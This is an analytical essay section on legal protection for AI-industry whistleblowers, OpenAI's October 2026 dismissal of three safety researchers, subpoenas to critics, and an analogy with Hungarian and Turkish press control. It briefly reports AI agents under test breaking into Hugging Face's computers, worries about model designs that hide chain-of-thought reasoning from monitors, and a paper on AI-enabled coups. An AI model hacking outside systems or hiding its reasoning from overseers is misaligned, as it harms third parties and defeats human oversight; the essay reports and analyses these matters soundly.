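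### Britain and the European Union

British law has protected warnings about dangers that break no law since the 1990s. Under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer is void to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure can reveal a crime, a breach of a legal duty, or an actual or likely danger to someone's health or safety. The worker must reasonably believe that the information shows one of these and that disclosing it is in the public interest.

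The lifelong clause that Google DeepMind's British staff found in their contracts is therefore void where it would prevent protected disclosures, even if the contract has no exemption for them and Google does not agree. Section 43J does not void the clause for other criticism.

A worker must meet further conditions for a disclosure to the press to be protected. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, she must not be acting for personal gain, and going to the press must be reasonable in the circumstances. Normally, she must also have first raised the matter with her employer or an official regulator, or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up. The law relaxes this last requirement for an exceptionally serious failure. An AI engineer may find it hard to choose a regulator, since the official list was drawn up around existing fields such as data protection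 and workplace safety.

Opinions get much less protection. British judges require a disclosure to contain enough factual detail to show the danger. If Hanna had worked in London, she might be protected for telling a journalist that her team skipped two of five planned tests on a model that could help people attack hospitals, but probably not for saying only that the company was reckless. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for classified military work. A tribunal would have wanted to know what facts he had conveyed.

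The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people, including former staff, who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act. A company cannot make people waive these rights by contract, and a person who reports within the rules does not break her confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed it was necessary to reveal the information. The same applies to disclosures to the press, under the strict conditions that OpenAI's policy describes for its European staff.

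European law addresses dangerous but legal conduct partly by making more of it illegal. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so an incomplete safety test that was legal in California in 2024 could now be a breach in Europe. The EU Whistleblower Directive also counts conduct as a breach if it defeats the purpose of EU rules while technically obeying them. The European AI Office, which supervises these models, opened a channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco could use it to report a model sold in Europe, but a European court would struggle to protect her from an employer in California.

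The table compares the protection each law offers to someone who has signed a non-disparagement agreement. It includes the federal bill to show what the bill would add.

| Law | Telling a regulator of a crime | Telling a regulator of a lawful danger | Telling the press of a lawful danger | Giving a harsh opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware contract law | Probably, on public policy grounds | Uncertain | Uncertain, and forfeiture is a real risk | Uncertain, and forfeiture is a real risk |
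| California employment law | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Federal labour law | Only if it concerns working conditions | Only if it concerns working conditions | Only if it concerns working conditions | Only about working conditions, and not for managers |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes, for securities law | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | For safety staff, if the crime poses a catastrophic risk or breaks SB 53 | For safety staff, if the risk is catastrophic | No | No |
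| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Yes, for federal law concerning AI | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | No | No |
| Britain's Employment Rights Act | Yes | Yes, if it threatens health or safety | Yes, under strict conditions | Rarely, without supporting facts |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes, if it breaches EU law in a listed field | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules, under strict conditions | No |

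## Dismissals, leak investigations and subpoenas as other pressures on critics

A company that gives up its ban on criticism can still dismiss an employee who criticizes it. Hanna had 30,000 vested and 18,000 unvested options when she left her first employer. If the company had dismissed her that day for something she said, she would have kept the vested options but lost the unvested ones without a clawback. At a share price of $50, she would have lost a gain of $864,000. American law forbids such punishment for some reports to the authorities, but rarely for public criticism.

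OpenAI's reversal in May 2024 helped former employees more than current ones. The company has since dismissed three safety researchers after a leak investigation and demanded documents from nonprofits that opposed its restructuring. Each time, it gave a reason unrelated to criticism, and outsiders have had little evidence for judging that reason.

### Retaliation and ordinary discipline

Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern or criticising the company, while enforcing confidentiality means punishing someone for revealing information they had promised to keep secret. The two can look identical from outside, since the same employee may have done both. One useful test is whether the company would have dismissed a colleague who handled the information in the same way but had never complained.

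Proof of a breach does not settle that question. Suppose 40 of Hanna's colleagues use an unapproved app to write to outside evaluators, and four of the 40 have criticised the company. If investigators check only those four people's phones, everyone they catch will be a critic. The company can then truthfully say that everyone it dismissed had broken a rule.

Written reasons for a dismissal help outsiders judge it, because they commit the company to one account that the employee can answer. A record of how the company treated other people who broke the same rule helps more, because it comes closest to showing how the company would have treated a colleague who had not complained. Timing is weaker evidence, because a dismissal two days after a critical post looks like retaliation, but a leak discovered that week would explain it equally well. An independent reviewer can examine secret material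 that the company cannot publish, provided that management does not control what the reviewer sees.

### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around 1 October 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that examined the incident, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

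All three had also worked on reading models' "chain of thought", the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. Researchers use it to catch misbehaviour. The three feared that new designs would let models reason for longer while writing less down. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree not to pursue designs that hide this reasoning from people. Balesni says he discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive.

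On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company opened a leak investigation. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes how security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that the leaker was Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. They saw that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with him. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

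The researchers say that OpenAI gave them different reasons, which Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* sets side by side.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
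| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove it |

Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. He also had a work reason to be in touch with Korbak, because METR had hired him to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first. In their open letter of 8 October, the three fired researchers denied being the source of the leak. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives.

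OpenAI replied the next day with a statement from its research leaders, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said they would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

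Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

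### Weighing the two accounts

The three say that OpenAI never told them in writing what sensitive information they had mishandled. The reasons for their dismissals differed, which does not prove that the company invented any of them, since three people can break three different rules. But OpenAI dismissed them at the same hour and defended the decisions in one statement, without saying who had done what. Wang says that she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

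There is little evidence on whether OpenAI treated employees consistently. The spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If he is right, many of his colleagues probably use them too. OpenAI has not said whether it disciplined any of them. Investigators also questioned other employees, which is weak evidence against the idea that they targeted three known critics. Nobody has published who those other employees were or what the investigators found on their phones.

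The timing fits both accounts. The researchers were pressing their concerns hard in August and September, and the leak became public on 1 September. People who want more outside oversight are also likely to talk to outsiders often, so an honest leak investigation might begin with the same people as a search for an excuse to dismiss critics.

No independent reviewer has published findings on the dismissals. OpenAI itself conducted the investigation it described as thorough. Understanding AI notes that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it, so OpenAI's denial is weak evidence. The researchers also have an obvious reason to deny a leak, since admitting one would make future employers hesitate to trust them with secrets.

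OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep a new model design secret, since it can be very valuable to a competitor and outside evaluators may work with several competitors. Anthropic told staff not to share "model architectures" even under an agreement that gives METR "employee-like access" to its systems. If one of the three passed such a design to an outsider without permission, most technology companies would also have dismissed that person.

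OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi sharply criticizes the company but grants that it may have legal, ethical and practical reasons for saying little. Those reasons weigh more against publishing the evidence than against showing it to the dismissed employees or to a reviewer both sides trust. Retaliation remains a serious possibility, but the public evidence does not prove it.

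Even if OpenAI acted properly, the case may make colleagues more cautious. Korbak told the *Journal* he was hearing that people at the company were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he has an interest in the dispute. Still, if OpenAI does not explain which contact it considered improper, cautious employees may avoid outside researchers altogether, even when their jobs require working with them.

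### After the dismissals

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. That question is the most useful because it concerns consistent treatment. The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November, but their letter did not compel OpenAI to answer.

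The lawmakers, citing the *New York Times*, added that months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August, the lawmakers wrote. If their account is accurate, the two employees were able to raise concerns inside the company, but OpenAI did not disclose those concerns to a member of Congress who asked about the attack.

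In their own letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni worried that people at the company now had to guess what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They urged it to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and not to use their own dismissal as an excuse to retreat from it.

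On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will see unreleased models, training data or monitoring records, depending on the assessment. In September, Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi concludes that the terms fall well short of that pledge. All three dismissed researchers called the agreements a retreat from it.

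The rules on talking to staff matter most to a would-be critic. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, includes her comments and OpenAI's response that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

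Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. A rule against publishing unchecked claims is sensible, and the right to report a refusal makes it harder for OpenAI to suppress an embarrassing claim. But an employee outside the approved group who wants to tell Apollo that her manager cut a test short has to accept that OpenAI will learn of the conversation. She would have more privacy using OpenAI's own anonymous reporting line.

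California sued OpenAI the same week. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development above safety and accountability, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim, but a lawsuit lets a state demand internal documents, which could eventually show how managers treated employees who objected.

### Earlier pressures at OpenAI

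Wang wrote that she and her colleagues "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". In the best-known earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for "allegedly leaking information", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, which cites The Information. Both men worked on the team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

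Aschenbrenner gave his version in a podcast interview that June. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed better protection against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party, and after a major security incident he shared it with the board. The personnel department then gave him an official warning for sharing it, according to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*. Before dismissing him, the company questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. The company has denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure.

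His case resembles those of 2026 in that a safety researcher consulted outsiders, believed he had removed the secrets, and lost his job over a leak. It differs in that OpenAI, by his account, told him exactly what he had done wrong, so he could describe the document in public and let listeners judge whether sharing it deserved dismissal. thezvi remarks that this specific explanation made OpenAI look worse. That gave the company an incentive to be vaguer in later cases, though whether it acted on that incentive is speculation.

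Several such cases are more worrying than one, but outsiders do not know how many other people OpenAI has dismissed over leaks, or how many of them had no particular views on safety. Without those numbers, they cannot tell whether the pattern reflects hostility towards critics or only that safety researchers share drafts with outsiders more often than other engineers do.

OpenAI can also limit criticism by deciding what its researchers publish. Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, resigned in October 2024 and wrote that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published work, according to Fortune (2024). He showed no great hostility, and thanked Altman, among others, for comments on a draft of his farewell post. Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo had told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI,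 which he blamed on the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying teams. A company may reasonably check papers for secrets, but if it never approves a paper, journalists have no dismissal or contract to discover.

### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

As a party to a lawsuit, OpenAI can subpoena people who never worked for it. A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify, and a court can punish someone who ignores it. In 2025, while fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit over its nonprofit mission, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. One was Encode, a small group that campaigned for California's SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home while he and his wife were having dinner. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students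 and former OpenAI employees.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief on Musk's side. He said it was fair to ask who was funding the groups and whether Musk was behind them. Calvin answered that Musk had not funded Encode, and he accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group The Midas Project, also denied any funding from Musk. He said he would have answered that question if OpenAI had just asked, but that it had instead demanded a record of everyone he had spoken to about its restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former employees.

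A company in a lawsuit may legitimately want to know whether its opponent is secretly paying apparently independent supporters. A narrow question about money would have been enough for that, but OpenAI also demanded messages with legislators about a state bill, which have little obvious connection to Musk's claims. The breadth of the demands is the best evidence for Calvin's reading. However, litigation lawyers routinely ask for more than they expect to get, and a recipient can ask a judge to narrow a subpoena. The demand is at least in writing and open to independent review, which OpenAI did not give the dismissed researchers. But objecting means paying legal fees, which are a far greater burden for a nonprofit with a handful of staff than for OpenAI.

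Former employees who had confided in a nonprofit might now also fear that their messages would reach OpenAI's lawyers. The company had released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it, but the release did not cover sharing confidential information, which the messages might contain.

### Open criticism in 2026

Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly in October 2025 that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. A year later, staff at AI companies were criticising their employers more often and more bluntly. Korbak posted in September 2026, shortly before his dismissal, that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say it. Balesni, while still at the company, wrote that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans.

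In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking for government help to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang later counted 1,386 signatories and estimated that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of staff at the leading developers. Korbak and colleagues report 394 signatories at OpenAI.

Signing such a letter is safer than criticising an employer alone, because a company cannot easily dismiss several hundred of its engineers. The signatories were also objecting to a race between companies more than to one employer's conduct, and by mid-September both Altman and Dario Amodei had endorsed a slower pace. Even so, a non-disparagement clause as broad as the one Google DeepMind used in Britain might have made some signatories hesitate.

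Jacob Coxon, acting alone, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, saying that he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. He would have lost that equity even if he had resigned silently, so his criticism apparently cost him nothing further. Someone deciding whether to explain a resignation on those terms has a much better choice than Kokotajlo had at OpenAI.

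The three researchers OpenAI dismissed also benefited from the 2024 change. About a week after losing their jobs, they publicly accused the company of punishing them for their safety work.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner a month before it gave up the clause, so it did not simply replace the clause with dismissals. Both kinds of pressure existed in 2024, and the company has since removed only the clause. Employees gained much more freedom to state opinions than to share the information behind them, and the boundary between the two became less clear after October 2026. A safety researcher at OpenAI can probably post that the company is careless without losing her vested equity, but she would be wise to get written permission before telling an outside evaluator why she thinks so.

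## The comparison with governments that silence critics and the press

The Google DeepMind staff who posted a "1984" emoji about their contracts were comparing their employer to a police state. A more careful comparison is with elected governments, several of which have quieted their critics mostly with money, lawsuits and new laws.

### How elected leaders quiet their critics

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democratic checks by those in office, usually through formally legal steps. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, uses the term more broadly to include coups. She finds that open election-day fraud and most kinds of coup have become rarer since the Cold War, while a slower method, which she calls "executive aggrandizement", is now more common. With this method, an elected leader weakens the checks on his power one by one, each time through a vote or decree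 he can present as the will of the people.

*The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard, 2021) draws on sixteen cases and argues that small, successive abuses divide and disorient the opposition. Opponents who would unite against a coup may disagree about whether to fight a new broadcasting rule. *Democracy in Trouble* compares countries where democracy survived a leader who committed such abuses with similar countries where it did not. It identifies the media as a common target, along with the courts and civil society.

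Bermeo describes how this worked in Turkey. In 2004 the government of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan revised the penal code so that prosecutors could charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial. Defamation laws followed, and Erdoğan himself used them widely against critics. Many media outlets belonged to holding companies that depended on government contracts, so their owners had a reason to fire troublesome reporters even if no official asked them to. Bermeo writes that journalists had to choose between speaking freely and having a job, and that more than eighty lost their jobs during the 2013 Gezi Park protests alone.

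Tax cases can serve the same purpose. The Harvard political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt recount in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that Turkey fined the Doğan media group about $2.5 billion for tax evasion in 2009. The group later sold parts of its business. Such cases are hard for outsiders to judge, because a newspaper owner may owe the tax even if the inspectors came because of what the newspaper printed.

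Ecuador under President Rafael Correa had a rule similar to a non-disparagement clause for the whole country. Bermeo reports that it barred coverage aimed at "destroying the prestige of a natural or juridical person or reducing their public ...". A juridical person is an organisation, such as a company. Read literally, the rule could make an accurate report illegal if the journalist meant it to damage someone's reputation.

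In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many modern autocrats use far less violence than twentieth-century dictators did and stay in power by convincing the public that they are competent. A better-informed minority can tell when a ruler is incompetent, so the ruler has to buy their silence or censor them before they persuade everyone else.

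### Hungary's media under Orbán

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary from 2010 until 2026. During that time, the country fell from 23rd to 74th in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index, according to The Star's *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026). Shortly before he lost power, the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2026) estimated that his party, Fidesz, directly or indirectly controlled about 80 per cent of the media market. His government denied pressuring the media.

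Hungary's government rarely closed media outlets. Frognews' *Мадяр спира и преструктурира държавните медии в Унгария* describes a more typical sequence, in which business people close to the government bought an outlet, replaced the editors and changed what it published. In 2018 the owners of hundreds of outlets donated them to a single foundation, KESMA. The government declared the arrangement strategically important, which exempted it from competition rules.

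State advertising kept friendly outlets in business. CIMA's *Soft Censorship and State Capture in Hungarian Media* (2015) warned of the "creeping strangulation" of the independent press through such financial incentives. Favouritism is hard to prove because a government can defend its advertising as ordinary public information.

In *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, Szeidl and Szucs (2021) compared where state-owned and private firms advertised around changes in government or media ownership. In an earlier version of the study, they report that state-owned firms heavily favoured politically connected newspapers and billboards under right-wing governments but not under left-wing ones. They also measured what the government got in return. The connected newspaper covered corruption less than an opposition newspaper did until the connected newspaper's owner publicly fell out with Orbán,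 after which the gap disappeared. Readers' tastes can't easily explain that change.

The subsidies were large for a small market. Mandiner, a pro-government magazine and website, received nearly 400 million forints of state advertising in half of 2025, according to 444's *Most látszik, hogy ennek nem sok köze volt az újságíráshoz* (2026). A foundation that owned it gave it another 1.1 billion. Mandiner still lost 1.1 billion forints on revenue of 3 billion.

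Fear of the government also influenced people who received nothing from it. Many private companies became afraid to advertise in independent outlets, according to *Hungary*, a report by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle republished by Fakti.bg. Klubrádió, a critical radio station, lost its frequency in early 2021 and survived online through listeners' donations. The EU's Court of Justice ruled five years later, in February 2026, that the Hungarian state had acted unlawfully.

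Journalists at Hungary's state broadcaster, MTVA, passed on the government's opinions as news. One employee later said that as a breadwinner they "could not afford" to resign on principle, according to The Standard's *Massive shake-up of Hungary media after Orban's exit*. OpenAI staff with most of their family's wealth in vested equity faced a milder form of the same financial pressure.

### Hungary after the 2026 election

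On 12 April 2026 the Tisza party, led by Orbán's former ally Péter Magyar, won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament (CMPF, *Hungary 2026*, 2026). The new government stopped state advertising in outlets friendly to Orbán, and many of them could not survive without it. Mediaworks, the largest conservative media company, had lost 14 billion forints in 2025. It announced 200 dismissals in June, and by August the news site 444 put the number at several hundred. Its main newspaper, Magyar Nemzet, went from daily to weekly.

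Hungary's public broadcaster, MTVA, suspended its news programmes on 7 July and apologised on air for years of "lying". Two weeks earlier, parliament had passed a new media law by 145 votes to 39. Digi24's *Sistemul instituțional al mass-media publice va fi în totalitate transformat în Ungaria* explains that a council of nine will oversee public media. The governing party, the opposition and professional media organisations each nominate three members. Nobody who has recently held political office can run the new broadcaster. Reform is unfinished, and Media and Journalism Research Center's *Hungary After Orbán* (2026) still called for better protection against abusive lawsuits and the repeal of laws that allow officials to monitor and harass journalists.

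Independent journalists have more freedom but not much more money. By November some of their donors had lost interest, and Klubrádió still did not know whether it would get a frequency back. Népszava, a centre-left newspaper, stopped printing in May because it owed money to its printer, Mediaworks.

The new government has also intervened in ways that worry press freedom groups. In August MTVA appointed a head of news but withdrew the appointment a day later, after Magyar and many others objected to the person's past work for outlets owned by Orbán's circle. Reporters Without Borders replied that appointments were none of the prime minister's business. According to Novinky's *V Maďarsku končí web nakloněný Orbánovi*, the finance minister had the head of Mandiner's publisher, who was also its editor, dismissed in September. Magyar Nemzet's *Ostrom alatt a polgári sajtó* (2026) described the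 conservative press as "under siege", though the newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so. CPJ's *Hungary's initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026) warns that the opportunity will be lost if one party's control replaces another's.

Orbán's government and Magyar's both withheld state advertising from outlets that opposed them. This could be punishment or the end of an unjustified subsidy, depending on whether the money now follows a rule that applies to every outlet, such as audience size. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raises a similar question about whether the company treated its employees consistently.

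### The comparison as an argument

Nobody appears to have published the full comparison between exit contracts and press control, so it is best treated as an analogy to be tested. The nearest work is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which asks how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. They point out that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and that AI systems might one day do that work instead. Their subject is the seizure of power, and exit contracts are at most a small part of it. The comparison adds a claim about how the people running an AI project could keep others from noticing an abuse. It can be set out as follows:

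1. The people who run a powerful AI project can abuse it.
2. Insiders, and the reporters they talk to, are among the few who can discover this and object.
3. A contract that penalises criticism weakens that check cheaply, legally and out of sight.
4. Governments that control the press weaken a similar check by similar means.
5. Such contracts therefore do in a company what press control does in a state.

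The first premise is easy to accept if "abuse" means skipping a promised safety test or misleading a regulator, since any company with secrets can do that. It is much more speculative if "abuse" means seizing power over a country. That danger depends on how far AI can replace the people whose cooperation a coup requires, and no public evidence suggests that an AI company is planning a coup. The comparison doesn't depend on this extreme version of the premise, but it matters much more if that version is true.

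The second premise has at least one good example. Microsoft admitted the early test of GPT-4 in Bing only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. But the premise leaves out a difference between companies and states. Voters informed by a free press can remove a government, while the public has no vote on who runs OpenAI. When former staff keep quiet, their silence misleads people who could restrain the company in other ways, such as legislators, regulators, directors and investors. Some of them can demand documents, which newspaper readers cannot, so they depend less on former staff volunteering information, though they still have to know which documents to ask for.

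### Cheap, legal and out of sight

The claim about cost is the most secure of the three in the third premise. Newspapers friendly to the government cost Hungary's taxpayers a great deal, and most of the system collapsed within months once the money stopped. OpenAI paid nothing extra for its ban on criticism. A lifelong promise also needs no annual budget, and a person who believes it is binding may keep it for decades.

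The legality of OpenAI's ban is more doubtful, since the company would probably have struggled to enforce it. But unlawful terms can still work for years if challenging them is slow, as Klubrádió discovered. Both the government and the company could also claim that people had agreed. Bermeo notes that elected leaders can present each step as carrying out a democratic mandate, and an employer can similarly present a signature as consent.

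OpenAI's terms were less visible than the Orbán government's advertising, because a secrecy clause hid them. Economists could measure the Hungarian government's favouritism by counting state advertisements in newspapers, but there is no way to count the interviews that former OpenAI staff did not give.

### How close the methods are

The fourth premise is about methods, and some of them match more closely than others.

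| What a government does | Nearest equivalent at an AI company | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds advertising from critical outlets | Excludes critics from tender offers | OpenAI threatened this, but no public evidence shows that it did it |
| Sues critics for defamation | Meta took Sarah Wynn-Williams to arbitration | She had signed a contract, while a journalist needs to have signed nothing |
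| Takes away a radio station's frequency | Cancels a critic's vested equity | The station loses its means of broadcasting, while the critic loses money |
| Has friendly investors buy newspapers | None | An AI company does not control the outlets that report on it |

The closest parallel is between governments that withhold advertising from critical newspapers and companies that exclude critics from tender offers. In both cases the critic keeps everything she owns but misses the next payment, which nobody had promised her. Retaliation is easy to deny because there are always other possible reasons for the decision. It can also be selective, because a government or company needs to punish only a few critics, or perhaps none, to discourage others. Some Hungarian companies avoided advertising in independent newspapers even though no written rule required it.

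Staff who saw the results of a safety test resemble the informed minority in Guriev and Treisman's theory, since they know better than the public how competent the leadership is. OpenAI combined the theory's two ways of dealing with such people by paying them well and then threatening to take the payment back if they spoke.

However, the evidence that dependence caused the silence is much weaker for OpenAI. The Hungarian newspaper began to cover corruption more like its competitor as soon as its owner broke with Orbán, but most former OpenAI staff stayed silent even after the company released them from their non-disparagement agreements.

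### What a company cannot do

Unlike a state, a company cannot imprison its critics. This difference matters, but less than it first appears, because leaders such as Orbán rarely needed prisons to quiet the press. Journalists feared losing their jobs, and media owners feared losing contracts. The Turkish government, however, could prosecute people as well as ruin them, and a journalist who has already lost her job has more to fear from such a state than from any employer.

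A state's rules also apply to everyone. Turkish journalists could not opt out of the penal code, but anyone who had never worked for OpenAI, or who had left without signing the agreement, could criticise the company freely. Even at the height of the secrecy, newspapers published plenty of criticism of OpenAI, lacking only what depended on inside knowledge. In much of rural Hungary, by contrast, people had trouble finding any alternative to the government's version of events, according to Frognews.

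Employees also consent to their contracts, and they can quit far more easily than citizens can emigrate. But OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticize the company, so quitting did not free them from its ban on criticism. Those who first saw the ban after earning their equity had little choice about agreeing to it.

A company may want these terms for commercial reasons, without any wish for power, because it wants to avoid bad publicity when hiring researchers and raising money. But the Hungarian system also ran partly on commercial motives. Szeidl and Szucs describe an exchange of favours in which media owners received advertising and the government received gentler coverage. An owner could take part without caring about politics, and the public would still be less informed.

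Motives help to predict when the suppression of criticism will end. A company that bans criticism to protect its reputation is likely to drop the ban once the ban causes a scandal. A ruler who may lose office or face trial has much more reason to keep suppressing criticism.

Ordinary employers and reformers also restrict what staff say to the press. While MTVA was preparing its return as an independent broadcaster in August 2026, its employees could not give interviews, and those who talked to reporters did so anonymously. Few people would call that rule alone a step towards autocracy. But it applied to current employees, whereas OpenAI's ban was meant to last for the rest of a person's life.

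The comparison holds only in part. OpenAI's terms could suppress criticism by methods that governments also use, and the people affected were unusually well informed. But the terms covered a small group and left courts, legislators and newspapers free to act. A closer equivalent would be a lifelong ban on criticism by former officials of one ministry, in a country with an otherwise free press. Such a ban could hide a serious danger if the ministry ran something the rest of the country did not understand.

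### Why OpenAI's terms collapsed so quickly

Six days after Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI promised to release most former staff from them. In Hungary, researchers had described the misuse of state advertising by 2015, but exposure alone did not end it. It continued until 2026, when voters had an opponent they were willing to elect and Orbán lost.

OpenAI faced pressures that could hurt it sooner. It was competing for researchers who could easily find work elsewhere and who would value its equity less if the company might take it back. Current staff could see that they would one day receive the same papers. Altman also wanted the trust of legislators who were deciding how to regulate AI. Nobody outside the company knows which of these pressures mattered most, but each existed because OpenAI needed something from other people.

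Exposure has changed less at other companies. Meta was still defending its order against Wynn-Williams seventeen months after obtaining it, and Google changed its terms only for new hires. Meta's dispute was with one former executive whom it had paid, so other employees had less reason to feel threatened. OpenAI's scheme may have collapsed because it was unusually harsh. A company that paid additional money for silence and clearly allowed people to talk to regulators might keep its critics quiet for much longer after a newspaper found out.

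The discovery also took some luck. *Democracy in Trouble* concludes that where democracies survived a leader who tried to dismantle them, the leader had made critical errors. OpenAI made one by putting its threat in writing, and only a few people had to refuse to sign or share their papers with others for the scheme to come out.

### If one project dominated

Such a quick reversal would be less likely if one AI company held decisive power because no competitor could catch up and governments and other businesses relied on its systems. A researcher who objected to its contracts would have no comparable place to work, and customers could not switch to another supplier. Legislators might hesitate to punish a company that ran their hospitals' software or their army's defences.

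Such a project might also need fewer people if AI systems did most of its research. Fewer people could then refuse to cooperate, which is the danger Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, and a leak would be less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who leaves has a 3 per cent chance of refusing to sign and telling a reporter. If 100 people leave, the chance that at least one of them talks is about 95 per cent. If only ten leave, it is about 26 per cent. A very alarming secret would make each person more likely to talk, but a small staff would still be easier to keep quiet.

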